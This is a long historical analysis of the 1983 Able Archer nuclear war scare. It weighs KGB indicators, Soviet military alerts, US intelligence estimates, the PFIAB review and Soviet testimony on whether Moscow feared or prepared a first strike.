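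Moscow also estimated that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the order to strike. If an officer had started counting on 2 November, the date in the British report, that period would have ended between 9 and 12 November, as NATO's players were firing their simulated weapons. There is no record that anyone made this calculation.

Two recent events had already produced the kind of signs the KGB was looking for. On 23 October a suicide bomber destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and American bases elsewhere tightened their security. Two days later the United States invaded Grenada, a former British colony in the Caribbean, and coded traffic between London and Washington increased. Soviet intelligence officers noticed both changes.

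The table compares the KGB's indicators with what Soviet intelligence officers could have observed in autumn 1983, and gives the date of each indicator's source. Indicators marked "1984 only" appear only in the KGB's 1984 catalogue, so officers had no known instruction to look for them in 1983.

| What Soviet observers could see | RYAN indicator it resembled | True cause |
|---|---|---|
| More guards and stricter checks at American bases | Activity at military bases (February 1983); alerts at bases (November 1983) | The Beirut bombing |
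| More coded traffic between London and Washington | Contacts between American and British leaders (November 1983) | The invasion of Grenada |
| Aircraft bringing thousands of American soldiers to Europe | Mass air transport of troops to Europe (1984 only) | Reforger and the rest of Autumn Forge |
| Messages taking NATO forces up to General Alert | Alerts in units and at bases (November 1983) | The new opening of the exercise |
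| Unfamiliar message formats | New channels of communication (November 1983; a loose match) | NATO's revised procedures |
| Requests to use nuclear weapons, and approvals | Signs of a decision to use nuclear weapons (February 1983) | Play between headquarters and response cells |
| Staff moving to another headquarters in gas masks | Staffs moving to reserve command centres; issue of protective gear (1984 only) | Orange's imaginary chemical attacks |
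| Aircraft carrying dummy warheads, if PFIAB's informants were right | Activity at nuclear weapons stores (February 1983; a loose match); issue of nuclear weapons to units (1984 only) | Practice in handling warheads |

Soviet observers could detect the alert messages, the new formats and the nuclear requests only by intercepting NATO's communications. Warsaw Pact listening units did concentrate on the exercise, but it is not clear how much they could read. Extra guards are visible from the road outside a base, and an eavesdropper can measure the volume of coded traffic without breaking the code. These two signs, both of which the KGB had asked for in 1983, were probably the easiest to notice, but neither had anything to do with Able Archer.

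According to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations in western Europe on 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert, and said one possible explanation was that the countdown to a first strike had begun. The bases had not gone on alert. The report probably arose from the tighter security after the Beirut bombing, though the text of the telegram has never been made public.

Jones argues that the unusual features of the exercise matched the indicators in the telegram of 5 November. He is right about the alert messages. NATO also practised consultations with cells in Washington and London, but someone watching from the street would hardly have noticed a handful of officers in the Ministry of Defence. Jones also lists the airlift and the change of headquarters, but these closely match indicators only in the later catalogue.

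The Soviet side also had an innocent explanation, because NATO announced the exercise and Soviet intelligence monitored it every year. The KGB made some allowance for large exercises in its 1984 catalogue. In its RYAN report for February, the KGB (1987) attributed increased activity among the top American and NATO commands mostly to preparations for that year's Wintex. Without the reports from November 1983, we cannot tell whether anyone in Moscow made the same allowance for Able Archer.

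Much of what the KGB would have considered strong evidence was missing. Nothing suggests that Western ministers left for their wartime shelters, whose locations the KGB had asked for in February, or that blood banks were stocking up. Many of the most telling indicators in the 1984 catalogue were also absent. NATO governments were not evacuating their officials or their soldiers' families, censoring the press or taking over merchant ships. Since American forces had not actually gone on alert, crews were not loading live nuclear bombs on to extra aircraft, and missile submarines were not hurrying out of port.

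A suspicious analyst could have replied that an attacker seeking surprise would skip most of these steps, but President Reagan's movements were harder to explain away. The KGB expected him to go into a shelter with his advisers before an attack. On 11 November, as NATO's players simulated their second round of nuclear strikes, he was giving a speech to the Japanese parliament in Tokyo.

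## What did Soviet forces do, and how did Western intelligence read it?

On the evening of 2 November 1983, five days before Able Archer began, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Their command posts had orders to bring in extra staff and keep watch around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment received the same order, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

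These details come from a January 1989 memorandum, "End of Tour Report Addendum", by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe in 1983 and later ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. He wrote it shortly before he retired. The State Department made it public in its *Editorial Note* (2021), an appendix to the department's documents on American relations with the Soviet Union. Perroots relied on still-secret reports by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He misdated the start of Able Archer to 3 November, but he probably had the NSA reports in front of him, because he gave their titles and times of issue.

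### The evidence for each measure

The most alarming report concerned the 4th Air Army in Poland. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise, the NSA reported that Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, chief of the Soviet air forces, had put all of its units on alert. According to the passage Perroots quoted, the alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Without the intercept, historians cannot tell whether those words reproduce Kutakhov's order or summarise what his units did.

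The evidence for nuclear bombs on aircraft in East Germany is less direct. A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off the jamming pods its aircraft were supposed to carry, because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, in other words "a warload". *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) states that these aircraft carried nuclear bombs. That may be right, but Perroots did not call the warload nuclear, and the phrase about nuclear weapons comes from the report on Poland.

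Evidence about the missile forces is thinner still. Miles accepts that some bases for intercontinental missiles raised their alert level and practised launches, but they stayed well below the level required for war. Commanders told the officers in the bunkers that an attack was more likely because of the 7 November holiday, not because of Able Archer. According to some accounts, mobile missiles also left their garrisons for hidden field positions. Perroots does not mention this, and American intelligence officials wrote in a 1989 reply to him that no Soviet strategic forces other than the air units had gone on high alert.

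| Reported measure | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter-bombers armed and on 30-minute alert in East Germany | NSA report of 4 November, described by Perroots | Strong for the alert; the type of weapon is an inference |
| 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with preparations for immediate nuclear use | NSA report of 2 December, quoted by Perroots | Strong for the alert; the nuclear preparations rest on one quoted phrase |
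| No flights from 4 to 10 November except for intelligence | PFIAB; Perroots implies a start on 3 November | Strong; the board only inferred the purpose, which was to keep aircraft free for combat |
| More than 36 intelligence flights over northern seas, significantly more than in earlier years | PFIAB | Fairly strong; the board thought they were probably looking for American warships moving forward |
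| Helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from stores to the units that would fire them | PFIAB | Moderate; the underlying intelligence is still secret |
| Higher alert and launch drills at some intercontinental missile bases | An interview recorded in 2007, cited by Miles | Fairly weak; a recollection 24 years later |
| Mobile missiles dispersed to field positions | Later accounts | Weak; the released American documents do not support it |

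The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* goes further and describes a rise in readiness across all Soviet forces. This looks like a misreading of PFIAB, which used "force-wide" when it criticised American analysts for treating the absence of such an alert as reassuring, even though the West had not seen one since the Second World War.

It is also unclear when the alert ended. Miles gives 9 November, the day NATO's players fired their first simulated nuclear weapons, which would mean Soviet commanders relaxed just as the exercise reached its most threatening stage. But American photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base on about the same day, and PFIAB reports that the halt to flights continued until the 10th. Perhaps some units stood down before others.

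### Why Perroots advised against an American alert

Perroots read the NSA's report on East Germany on the morning of 5 November. He told General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, that there was unusual activity, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of his real aircraft. Perroots said he would watch the situation carefully but had "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", and Minter's forces did not go on alert.

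Perroots had no report from Poland at that point, and he had never heard of RYAN. Before the 5th, he had noticed only one unusual thing, that Soviet listening units had not gone home after the earlier exercises of Autumn Forge. He did not know about the halt to flights either, because every quiet day had an ordinary explanation. There was no flying on Thursday or Friday, the weekend followed, and Monday was the anniversary of the Revolution. American intelligence did not issue a warning until about 9 November, after it had photographed the armed fighters and a week after Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday, because the coincidence "causes a warning problem that can never be solved".

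Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The report on Poland came from an especially sensitive source, and the NSA did not send such material electronically to the American intelligence centre at Börfink in West Germany. Perroots wrote that the alert had never appeared in the American warning system, but the officials who answered him in 1989 wrote that the system had shown Soviet air units in both countries on high alert. The State Department printed both statements without resolving the contradiction, though PFIAB's account is closer to Perroots's.

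Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he "later found out". PFIAB called his recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed". This casts doubt on the idea that better surveillance would have made 1983 safer. He would have learned from the missing reports that the Soviet alert was larger than he knew and partly nuclear, but not that it might be defensive. For that he needed to know what the KGB had been telling its officers to look for, and American intelligence did not receive Oleg Gordievsky's full account of this until 1985.

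In the addendum, Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun "a precautionary generation of forces", meaning the arming and manning of real aircraft, before they had more information. Crews at American bases, including his own at Ramstein, were already pretending to do this in drills. NATO's forces were also in a simulated State Orange, a stage of the alliance's alert system unrelated to the "Orange" side in the exercise. According to Perroots, Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from that stage. A real American alert would therefore have matched what those analysts expected. That does not mean Soviet commanders would have fired, and Perroots was uncertain whether war had been "a possibility at all".

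The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis and the National Warning Staff, which watched for signs of war on behalf of all the agencies, wrote the reply. They discussed his worry that another officer in his position, even one with better intelligence, might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". They agreed that commanders in Europe needed faster assessments from Washington. Otherwise they thought he had raised no new issues and offered no data that would change the official view of Soviet intentions. They described his case as a paradox, in which he believed he had made the correct judgement for the wrong reasons, and offered no solution.

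### The estimate of May 1984

Washington took little notice of the Soviet alert in November 1983. The president's daily intelligence briefing did not mention it, and Robert McFarlane, then national security adviser, told PFIAB that he could not remember hearing of the exercise. But in 2009 he told Nate Jones that Reagan had been thinking about the Soviet reaction during his trip to Asia that month, and that the two of them had discussed it several times. The earlier statement is more believable because he made it closer to the events and it is consistent with the alert's absence from the daily briefings.

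Three days after the exercise, the Pentagon and the CIA completed a joint assessment of the nuclear balance. In it they admitted that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was imminent (National Security Archive, 2013). In effect, they lacked the Soviet indicator list. At the end of December, a CIA analyst concluded that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war to stop the new missiles in Europe and divide NATO. In the analyst's view, Soviet leaders were really worried about the balance of power five to ten years ahead.

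By March 1984 the British government, drawing on Gordievsky, had begun pressing the Americans to take Soviet fear seriously. The British ambassador called on Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but did not explain the events clearly. The department's intelligence bureau had prepared a sceptical account for Eagleburger, and the official responsible said it was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office just wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles, so they treated the British warning much as they treated Soviet ones, as an attempt to influence American policy.

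The American agencies issued a joint Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment of an urgent question, on 18 May. Its main author was Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. The agencies "strongly" believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States".

Ermarth and his colleagues saw no general preparation for war. Only selected air units had raised their readiness during Able Archer, and the analysts thought a government that expected a nuclear attack would have alerted far more. Soviet diplomats had shown no fear in private over the previous six months. Each unusual activity, from naval exercises to missile tests, seemed to have a military or political purpose that was enough to explain it. The analysts conceded that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was "elaborate" and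 "somewhat greater than usual", but they classed it as a counter-exercise.

The National Security Archive disputes the point about diplomats by citing Yuri Andropov's June 1983 warning to the American envoy Averell Harriman about a dangerous "red line". That conversation fell outside the six months the analysts were describing, so it doesn't contradict them. A better objection is that the analysts did not soften their main conclusion, even though they admitted having inadequate information on how Moscow interpreted American exercises and allowed, deep in the document, that the war talk might reflect real worry.

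Ermarth defended the estimate long afterwards. Miles quotes his view that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans", and that the value of such an estimate lay in the process, which "double checks data, triple checks judgments". But such checking is more likely to catch errors of fact than an assumption that all the reviewers share. Most of them knew that the United States had no plan to attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone thought otherwise.

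Ten days after the estimate, the State Department had a version ready for the NATO allies that omitted every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet response. Careless editing left a mention of three sources of uncertainty but a list of only two. The removal of the Able Archer material may partly explain why senior NATO participants later told the alliance's historian that they remembered no unusual Soviet reaction.

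### Casey's memorandum and the cost of a signal

On 19 June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum on what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness, compiled by the National Warning Staff. The Soviet Union had delayed troop rotations, called up more reservists, extended tours of duty, converted tractor factories to tank production and stopped lending army trucks for the harvest.

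Casey argued that the sacrifices a government makes help to show whether it is bluffing, because a bluffing government wants its opponent to bear the burden while it gives up little itself. The Soviet Union gave up food, consumer goods and the goodwill of its own soldiers to take these measures, which to Casey added "a dimension of genuineness" to its expressions of concern. Such sacrifices are evidence against a pure bluff, but they can't distinguish a government preparing to defend itself from one preparing to attack, and Casey's own covering phrase was about aggressiveness.

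The harvest trucks show why Soviet behaviour was hard to interpret. A general staff that feared an attack would keep its trucks back from the harvest so that they were not scattered across the countryside, but so would one that was planning an invasion. PFIAB noted that the Soviets had last kept them back before entering Czechoslovakia in 1968. The trucks might also have been a display for American satellites. In August 1984 the agencies favoured a more routine explanation, that such changes were "in line with long-evolving plans and patterns". The Americans had the same problem reading Soviet intentions as the KGB had reading Western ones. They had plenty of accurate observations of Soviet behaviour, but each was compatible with fear, aggression, propaganda or routine.

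According to McFarlane, Casey's memorandum surprised Reagan, who called the events "really scary". McFarlane himself thought the Soviets might be trying to split Europe from the United States. He found it hard to believe that they feared an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Reagan had begun to consider that the fear might be real even before he read the memorandum. On 14 June he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were plotting against the United States, but that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet their leader to find out whether this was true.

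The day after Casey's memorandum, Ermarth and a colleague gave the director talking points that considerably softened it. They suggested he say that he had not meant to imply "any immediate danger of hostile Soviet action", and that the May estimate still stood. In August, the agencies issued a second estimate, repeating the May conclusion almost word for word. They listed the unusual military activities and explained nearly all of them away. For example, they attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts went on operating long after it ended.

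### What PFIAB found in 1990

Over the next few years the agencies took several positions on the scare. In July 1985 they judged that the Soviets had probably not meant secret intelligence orders to reach the West. This weakened the case that the scare was propaganda, since orders the West never saw could not frighten it. In December 1987 they wrote that top Soviet leaders had generally not believed a surprise attack was a serious prospect. In a tightly restricted annex in 1988, they accepted that RYAN had arisen from high-level political concern, but they repeated the old doubts in the more widely read estimate that December.

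Perroots sent his addendum to PFIAB, among others. The board then spent a year investigating, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", though it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. It also wrote that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike. The board thought American agencies had understated the risk in their assessments for Reagan.

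PFIAB most strongly criticized analysts for relying on the absence of certain Soviet preparations. The West had not observed a general Soviet alert for almost forty years, so analysts had little idea what Soviet leaders who feared an attack would do first. They never specified which defensive steps they expected to see. They also seem to have assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. Some intelligence officials told the board that the Soviets might have deliberately limited the alert to prepare for an attack without making the crisis worse.

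This argument is persuasive as criticism of the estimate's certainty but weaker as evidence of Soviet fear, because a theory that fits both a small alert and a large one gains little support from either. The board conceded that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle more likely, and that some of its own confidence came from later information. Its main complaint was that the analysts had committed to one explanation without asking what would follow if they were wrong. It wanted them to present propaganda, a power struggle and real fear side by side as possible explanations.

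By 1989 Ermarth was chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, so he had to forward the official reply to Perroots. In a covering note he judged that "the failing here was not grave". He was assessing his own work, so his verdict deserves slightly less weight. Miles, who agrees with Ermarth on the substance, makes the more serious objection to PFIAB that American documents can show what Americans came to believe about Soviet fear but not whether Soviet leaders felt it.

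### The removal of the Perroots text

The State Department published the addendum in February 2021. The National Security Archive, which had already sued the Defense Intelligence Agency for the document, then asked the CIA for a copy of the original. The CIA refused. Federal judge James Boasberg upheld the refusal, reasoning that the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", and an appeals court agreed in 2024.

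By then the whole volume had disappeared from the State Department's website. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that it disappeared in 2022 and returned in January 2025. It came back without the 15 pages that held the addendum, the official reply to Perroots and a memorandum on McFarlane's recollections. The Washington Post disclosed the deletion in November 2025. This is the first known case of the department removing documents from the series after declassifying and publishing them.

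The department told the newspaper that the courts had upheld withholding the information and that it "was not required to provide public notice". The National Security Archive (2025) replied that the appeals court had not addressed removing material already in print, and that most of the deleted pages were never at issue in the lawsuit. It posted copies of the deleted pages on 14 November 2025. The text is therefore still available, but the original memorandum and the NSA reports behind it are not, so historians who want to check the phrase about immediate nuclear use still have only a transcription.

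## Did Soviet leaders believe that an attack was coming?

Historians who disagree about 1983 are often answering different questions. A person can believe that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike for years and still doubt that Able Archer frightened them. At least four claims go by the name "war scare":

- Soviet leaders feared in general that the United States might strike first.
- Some Soviet officers thought Able Archer 83 might hide such a strike.
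- The top leaders in Moscow thought so too.
- Moscow came close to preempting.

The evidence is good for the first claim on this list and weaker for each later one. In *Countdown to declassification*, Jones (2013) wrote that the Kremlin had genuinely feared an imminent full-scale war, but the Soviet documents he cited mostly concern the general fear of war. Miles mainly disputes the idea that war nearly broke out, and he says less about the doubts that officers below the leadership may have had.

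### Fear of an American first strike

Several people besides Oleg Gordievsky described a general fear of attack. Fischer cites Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer then stationed in Leningrad, who remembered a "paranoid cable" from Andropov in 1981 about the growing threat of nuclear apocalypse, and Yuri Shvets, who served at the Washington residency and wrote that material from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Vitaly Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence department, said that he and his colleagues considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. In October 1983 Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister and a member of the Politburo, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the new American missiles were part of a strategy "to conduct a nuclear first strike".

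It is harder to tell what Andropov believed. In July 1981, less than two months after ordering the KGB to watch for a nuclear attack, he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He said the Americans wanted superiority so that they could declare checkmate without fighting. The National Security Archive presents this remark as ominous, while Miles presents it as reassuring. Miles's reading fits the words better, but he stops quoting just before Andropov's next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong." Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely but would be ruinous has good reason to order a watch for it, so the remark is consistent with the creation of RYAN.

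Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that none of the general secretaries he had served believed an attack could come at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov.

Andropov also feared war by accident. In January 1983 he told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the person at the nuclear button "could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". Indicators such as cancelled dinner engagements in Washington would not have given warning of a war that started this way.

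Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that Soviet leaders manufactured much of the public alarm to turn people against the American missiles. He quotes Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior foreign policy aide in the Kremlin, as admitting that "we scared our own people". This is a good reason not to treat the public's fear as evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, but it does not explain what they told one another in secret.

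Miles has a better argument from the satellite alarm of 26 September. The General Staff immediately accepted Stanislav Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false, and commanders who constantly expected an attack would probably have challenged him, although they also had no radar contact to contradict him. The general fear was real, but most officials seem to have feared an attack in the coming years more than an imminent one. The fear was probably strongest in Andropov and Ustinov, whom Gordievsky considered more alarmist than the rest of the Politburo.

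### Did any officers suspect the exercise?

Gordievsky is the main witness for the belief that Able Archer might be a cover for an attack, and he has told the story several times. The journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd first made it public in 1988, writing that the Kremlin had pressed "what came close to a panic button", but he gave no sources. In 1990 Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew wrote that paranoia at KGB headquarters had reached its peak during the exercise. They described urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases, sent on either 8 or 9 November (Gordievsky could not remember which). In the collection of KGB documents they published next, the countdown to a first strike had become only "one of several possible explanations" for the alert. Gordievsky repeated his account in his 1995 autobiography. Much later, according to Miles, he told his biographer Ben Macintyre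 that the exercise showed paranoia was growing but was "not a cause of urgent concern".

The most frightening version therefore has the least documentary support, and Gordievsky's later words are fairly mild. Still, his critics have not shown that he invented the telegrams. Nobody has found a copy, but historians would not expect to have one, because the KGB's archives in Moscow have never been generally open. Viktor Cherkashin and other KGB officers who were in Washington do not recall such a message, but in Gordievsky's account it went to stations in western Europe.

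Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications" and said that the General Staff would hardly have shared its secrets with a KGB man bound for a Western embassy. He was right that Gordievsky could not know what the General Staff thought, but Gordievsky did not need its secrets to read a telegram addressed to his own station. A bigger problem for Gordievsky's account is that he copied and published the KGB's telegrams of February and 5 November, but not the most important one.

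Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian who calls the episode a "non-crisis", has suggested that KGB sources passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread the resulting reports. Miles finds this the most plausible explanation. Gordievsky's own account makes it plausible, since he wrote that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. A rumour could have travelled from an informant to London to Moscow and back out to other stations without convincing anyone who handled it. But even if Kramer is right, talk of an attack under cover of the exercise was circulating in the KGB.

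Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, says his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he answered that he saw no sign of it. In a 2015 interview he added that the Soviets had been completely convinced that Able Archer was a cover for a real strike. If they had been, they would have had less need to ask him. Rupp was in a position to know what his handlers asked, but not what anyone in Moscow believed. He also gave the interview 32 years later, when the story of the war scare was famous.

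The Stasi's surviving files are another reason for caution about Rupp. The historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out that when Stasi officers shredded their files in late 1989, they spared papers that showed off their competence or made them look like peacemakers. The story that Rupp, a Stasi spy, calmed the Soviet Union and helped to prevent a nuclear war does both, and historians can confirm only part of it.

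The best evidence comes from Viktor Yesin, later a colonel general, who worked in the operations department of the Soviet missile forces in 1983 and was responsible for the SS-20 missiles. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not really preparing a nuclear blow. In the fuller text published by the National Security Archive, Yesin added that "of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a nuclear strike. He also said that his forces went on "combat alert" and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours, but never came close to a launch. He was speaking more than twenty years afterwards, and other evidence that the missile forces went on alert is thin. But he had no stake in Gordievsky's reputation, and it is ordinary for a professional officer to believe he is watching an exercise and still prepare in case he is wrong.

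American intelligence analysts wrote in their May 1984 estimate that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened readiness "in what was declared to be a threat of possible aggression" (quoted in Jones). Armies use such phrases freely, and a commander might have used the same words just to practise an alert. But together with Yesin's recollection, the declaration makes it likely that some officers considered an attack possible, though improbable.

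The speeches that launched RYAN, the alert of the air forces and Ustinov's public complaint about NATO's exercises all have independent sources. But the claim that links them, that KGB headquarters connected this exercise with a countdown to attack, depends almost wholly on Gordievsky. Many later warnings also relied on him. The British appeal to Washington in early 1984 drew on his reports, and Miles argues that General Perroots changed his mind about the danger because of Gordievsky, not because of anything new about Soviet forces. The British, Perroots and Gordievsky are therefore largely a single source on Soviet fear rather than three independent ones.

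### What did the top leaders know?

Kramer used the records of two Politburo meetings held soon after the exercise, and Miles treats them as strong evidence that the leaders had not just been through a nuclear scare. On 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, the Politburo discussed only domestic business, such as choosing members for the Supreme Soviet. On 24 November it discussed the economy and decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

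The argument depends on whether a scare would have appeared in such records. The Politburo did meet and keep a record after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. At that emergency meeting on 2 September, which Konstantin Chernenko chaired because Andropov was ill, members discussed the consequences frankly. But probably no more than three leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and they could have conferred without calling the whole Politburo. Some Politburo papers also remain closed.

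The National Security Archive proposes that the important conversations took place at Andropov's hospital bed, where he summoned ministers and generals. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, later described Andropov as "fully engaged" in running the country and its defence from there. Miles replies that, according to Andropov's security detail, nobody made an emergency visit during the exercise. He adds that most of the people who would have been at the bedside later denied there had been a scare. This is a reasonable answer, though that recollection from the security detail dates from 2007, and a minister could have raised the exercise during an ordinary visit. The bedside theory explains why there would be no record of such a conversation, but it is not evidence that one happened.

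Soviet memoirs are harder to reconcile with a leadership scare. Miles lists more than twenty Russian memoirs and biographies, none of which mentions Able Archer. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, and Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, both told the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff that the exercise never came to their attention. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence and so oversaw RYAN, called the shooting down of the airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade. These men disagreed about nearly everything else, and several had reason to embarrass their former colleagues or to remind readers how close Reagan had brought the world to war. It would be odd if all of them had forgotten or hidden the same scare.

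Their silence is also limited as evidence. Andropov and Ustinov, the two leaders most likely to have believed in an attack, both died in 1984 without writing about it. Gorbachev worked mainly on agriculture and the economy in 1983. Kornienko once showed a Foreign Ministry colleague a KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared for a first strike, perhaps against Soviet command centres. The colleague's story does not contradict Kornienko's statement that he had never heard of Able Archer, but it shows that he could still have read alarming KGB reports.

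Akhromeyev's failure to remember Able Archer is weaker evidence than it looks. When the journalist Don Oberdorfer asked him about it in 1990, he did not recognise the name, but he said that "the most dangerous" NATO exercises were Autumn Forge and Reforger. Able Archer was the last part of Autumn Forge, so he may well have followed it under the larger name. A marshal with several dozen exercises to remember might not have known the name Able Archer, although specialists in the East did. An East German intelligence report of 1981 used "Able Archer 81" in its title, and Soviet officers printed "Able Archer 83" in Cyrillic three months after the exercise.

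The confusion over names can explain why some witnesses said they had never heard of the exercise, but not why others who remembered the period well denied that anyone expected an attack. Akhromeyev told Oberdorfer that in 1983 he had thought the United States might start a war, but had felt no immediate threat of one. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, recalled "frightening situations" that year but no sense of an immediate threat. He suggested that the KGB might have exaggerated the tension because its officers did not understand military affairs. Gely Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev, could not remember a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet he did not think war was imminent either. A reader could dismiss one such statement as an old soldier's pride, but together they consistently describe senior officers who were tired and worried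 but did not expect an immediate attack.

Miles adds documents from East German and Czechoslovak archives. On 14 September 1983 the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told his country's leader that the autumn exercises would be much like those of earlier years, but with fewer troops. East German military analysts knew much of the script in advance. They wrote that the rehearsal of nuclear war was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. A Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered Able Archer in little more than a page.

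These documents show that Moscow's allies understood the exercise well, but their dates limit what they can prove. Hoffmann spoke almost two months before Able Archer, and the Czechoslovak report is from 1984. The East German analysis, which contains the most reassuring sentence, refers in its title to the forthcoming exercise Wintex-Cimex 83, which NATO held in March. Miles explains that Warsaw Pact observers regarded Wintex and Able Archer as linked and covered both in the same report. Even so, the title suggests that the analysts wrote before March, and therefore before the shooting down of the airliner, the invasion of Grenada and the KGB's November telegrams. None of the three documents records what anyone thought during Able Archer. Knowing the exercise's script would not have ruled out an attack either, since the KGB feared that an attacker would use a genuine exercise as cover.

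The best evidence that a top leader was concerned is an article Ustinov wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 19 November. He said it was harder and harder to tell NATO's exercises from "a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". He didn't say it was impossible, so the National Security Archive goes too far in treating this as a public admission that the Soviets could not tell an exercise from an attack. He was also complaining about troops in the field during Autumn Forge, which by his count involved 300,000 people from Norway to Turkey, whereas Able Archer consisted of messages between headquarters. He used the point to argue for better prepared and better equipped Soviet forces, days before the West German parliament voted on the Pershing missiles. He may have been frightened, but he could also have written the article just to get more money and encourage a no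 vote in Bonn.

In February 1984 *Military Thought*, the General Staff's confidential journal, published a long analysis of NATO's exercises of the previous year, including Able Archer. Since the journal was not meant for Western readers, propaganda is a less likely motive. The writer begins with Ustinov's warning, then reports that, according to Western military observers, it had been difficult in 1983 to tell training from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression". The National Security Archive suspects that the writer attributed this judgement to Western observers so that he could criticise the Soviet military indirectly. That is possible, but Soviet writers also routinely cited Western sources, and an officer who opened with the minister's words was doing what was expected of him.

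Both texts are good evidence against Miles's statement that top policymakers paid the exercise "no heed". Yesin also said with "a high degree of confidence" that Ogarkov, the chief of staff, was in the protected central command post at the climax of the exercise. If Yesin is right, Ogarkov was paying attention, as was Ustinov, the defence minister, who complained about the exercise in the newspaper. But nothing from the Soviet side yet shows that Andropov, Ustinov or Ogarkov thought an attack was coming, and on balance they probably did not.

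### How close was Moscow to striking first?

The National Security Archive, the main proponent of the view that the war scare was real, now accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch in response to Able Archer. Some popular books say that the Soviet Union came close to launching a nuclear attack. Taylor Downing wrote in *1983* that the exercise brought the world to "the very brink of nuclear war", and Marc Ambinder wrote in *The Brink* that Soviet leaders "prepared to strike first". Miles points out that many of the people interviewed for Downing's project contradicted the idea that the Soviet Union was about to attack.

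The Soviet armed forces practised preemption. General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, wrote that in the 1983 exercise Zapad ("West") they rehearsed a strike to disrupt an enemy's surprise attack. But in the scenario they already had "reliable data" that the enemy's highest leaders had decided to attack. A full car park or a change in message formats would not have met that standard. Vitaly Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, described a plan to launch the silo-based missiles once an American attack was under way. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, insisted that preemption was the basic Soviet posture. These men disagree about doctrine, but none of them remembers preparing for either kind of strike that November.

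Soviet officers also thought they would recognize a real order to release nuclear weapons if they heard one. According to Batenin, they listened to NATO's hourly test of its nuclear release circuits, and Kryuchkov confirmed that they had this access. They may have been overconfident, because NATO had changed its nuclear procedures that year. Still, they had better evidence than a list of suspicious events, and what they heard apparently did not alarm them.

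November was also a strange time for the United States to attack. The Pershing II, the missile that Soviet planners most feared in a first strike, had not yet arrived in Europe. NATO had sent some older Pershing 1As to field positions for the exercise, but Warsaw Pact observers knew that these had a range of at most 740 kilometres. A Soviet leader who believed the United States planned a first strike had good reason to expect it later.

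None of this proves that the margin of safety was wide. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that an order to fire took only 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country. Soviet leaders could have decided to launch and done so with little visible preparation. But the claim that they nearly did is unsupported, because there is no evidence that they were considering a launch.

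### A route to war from below

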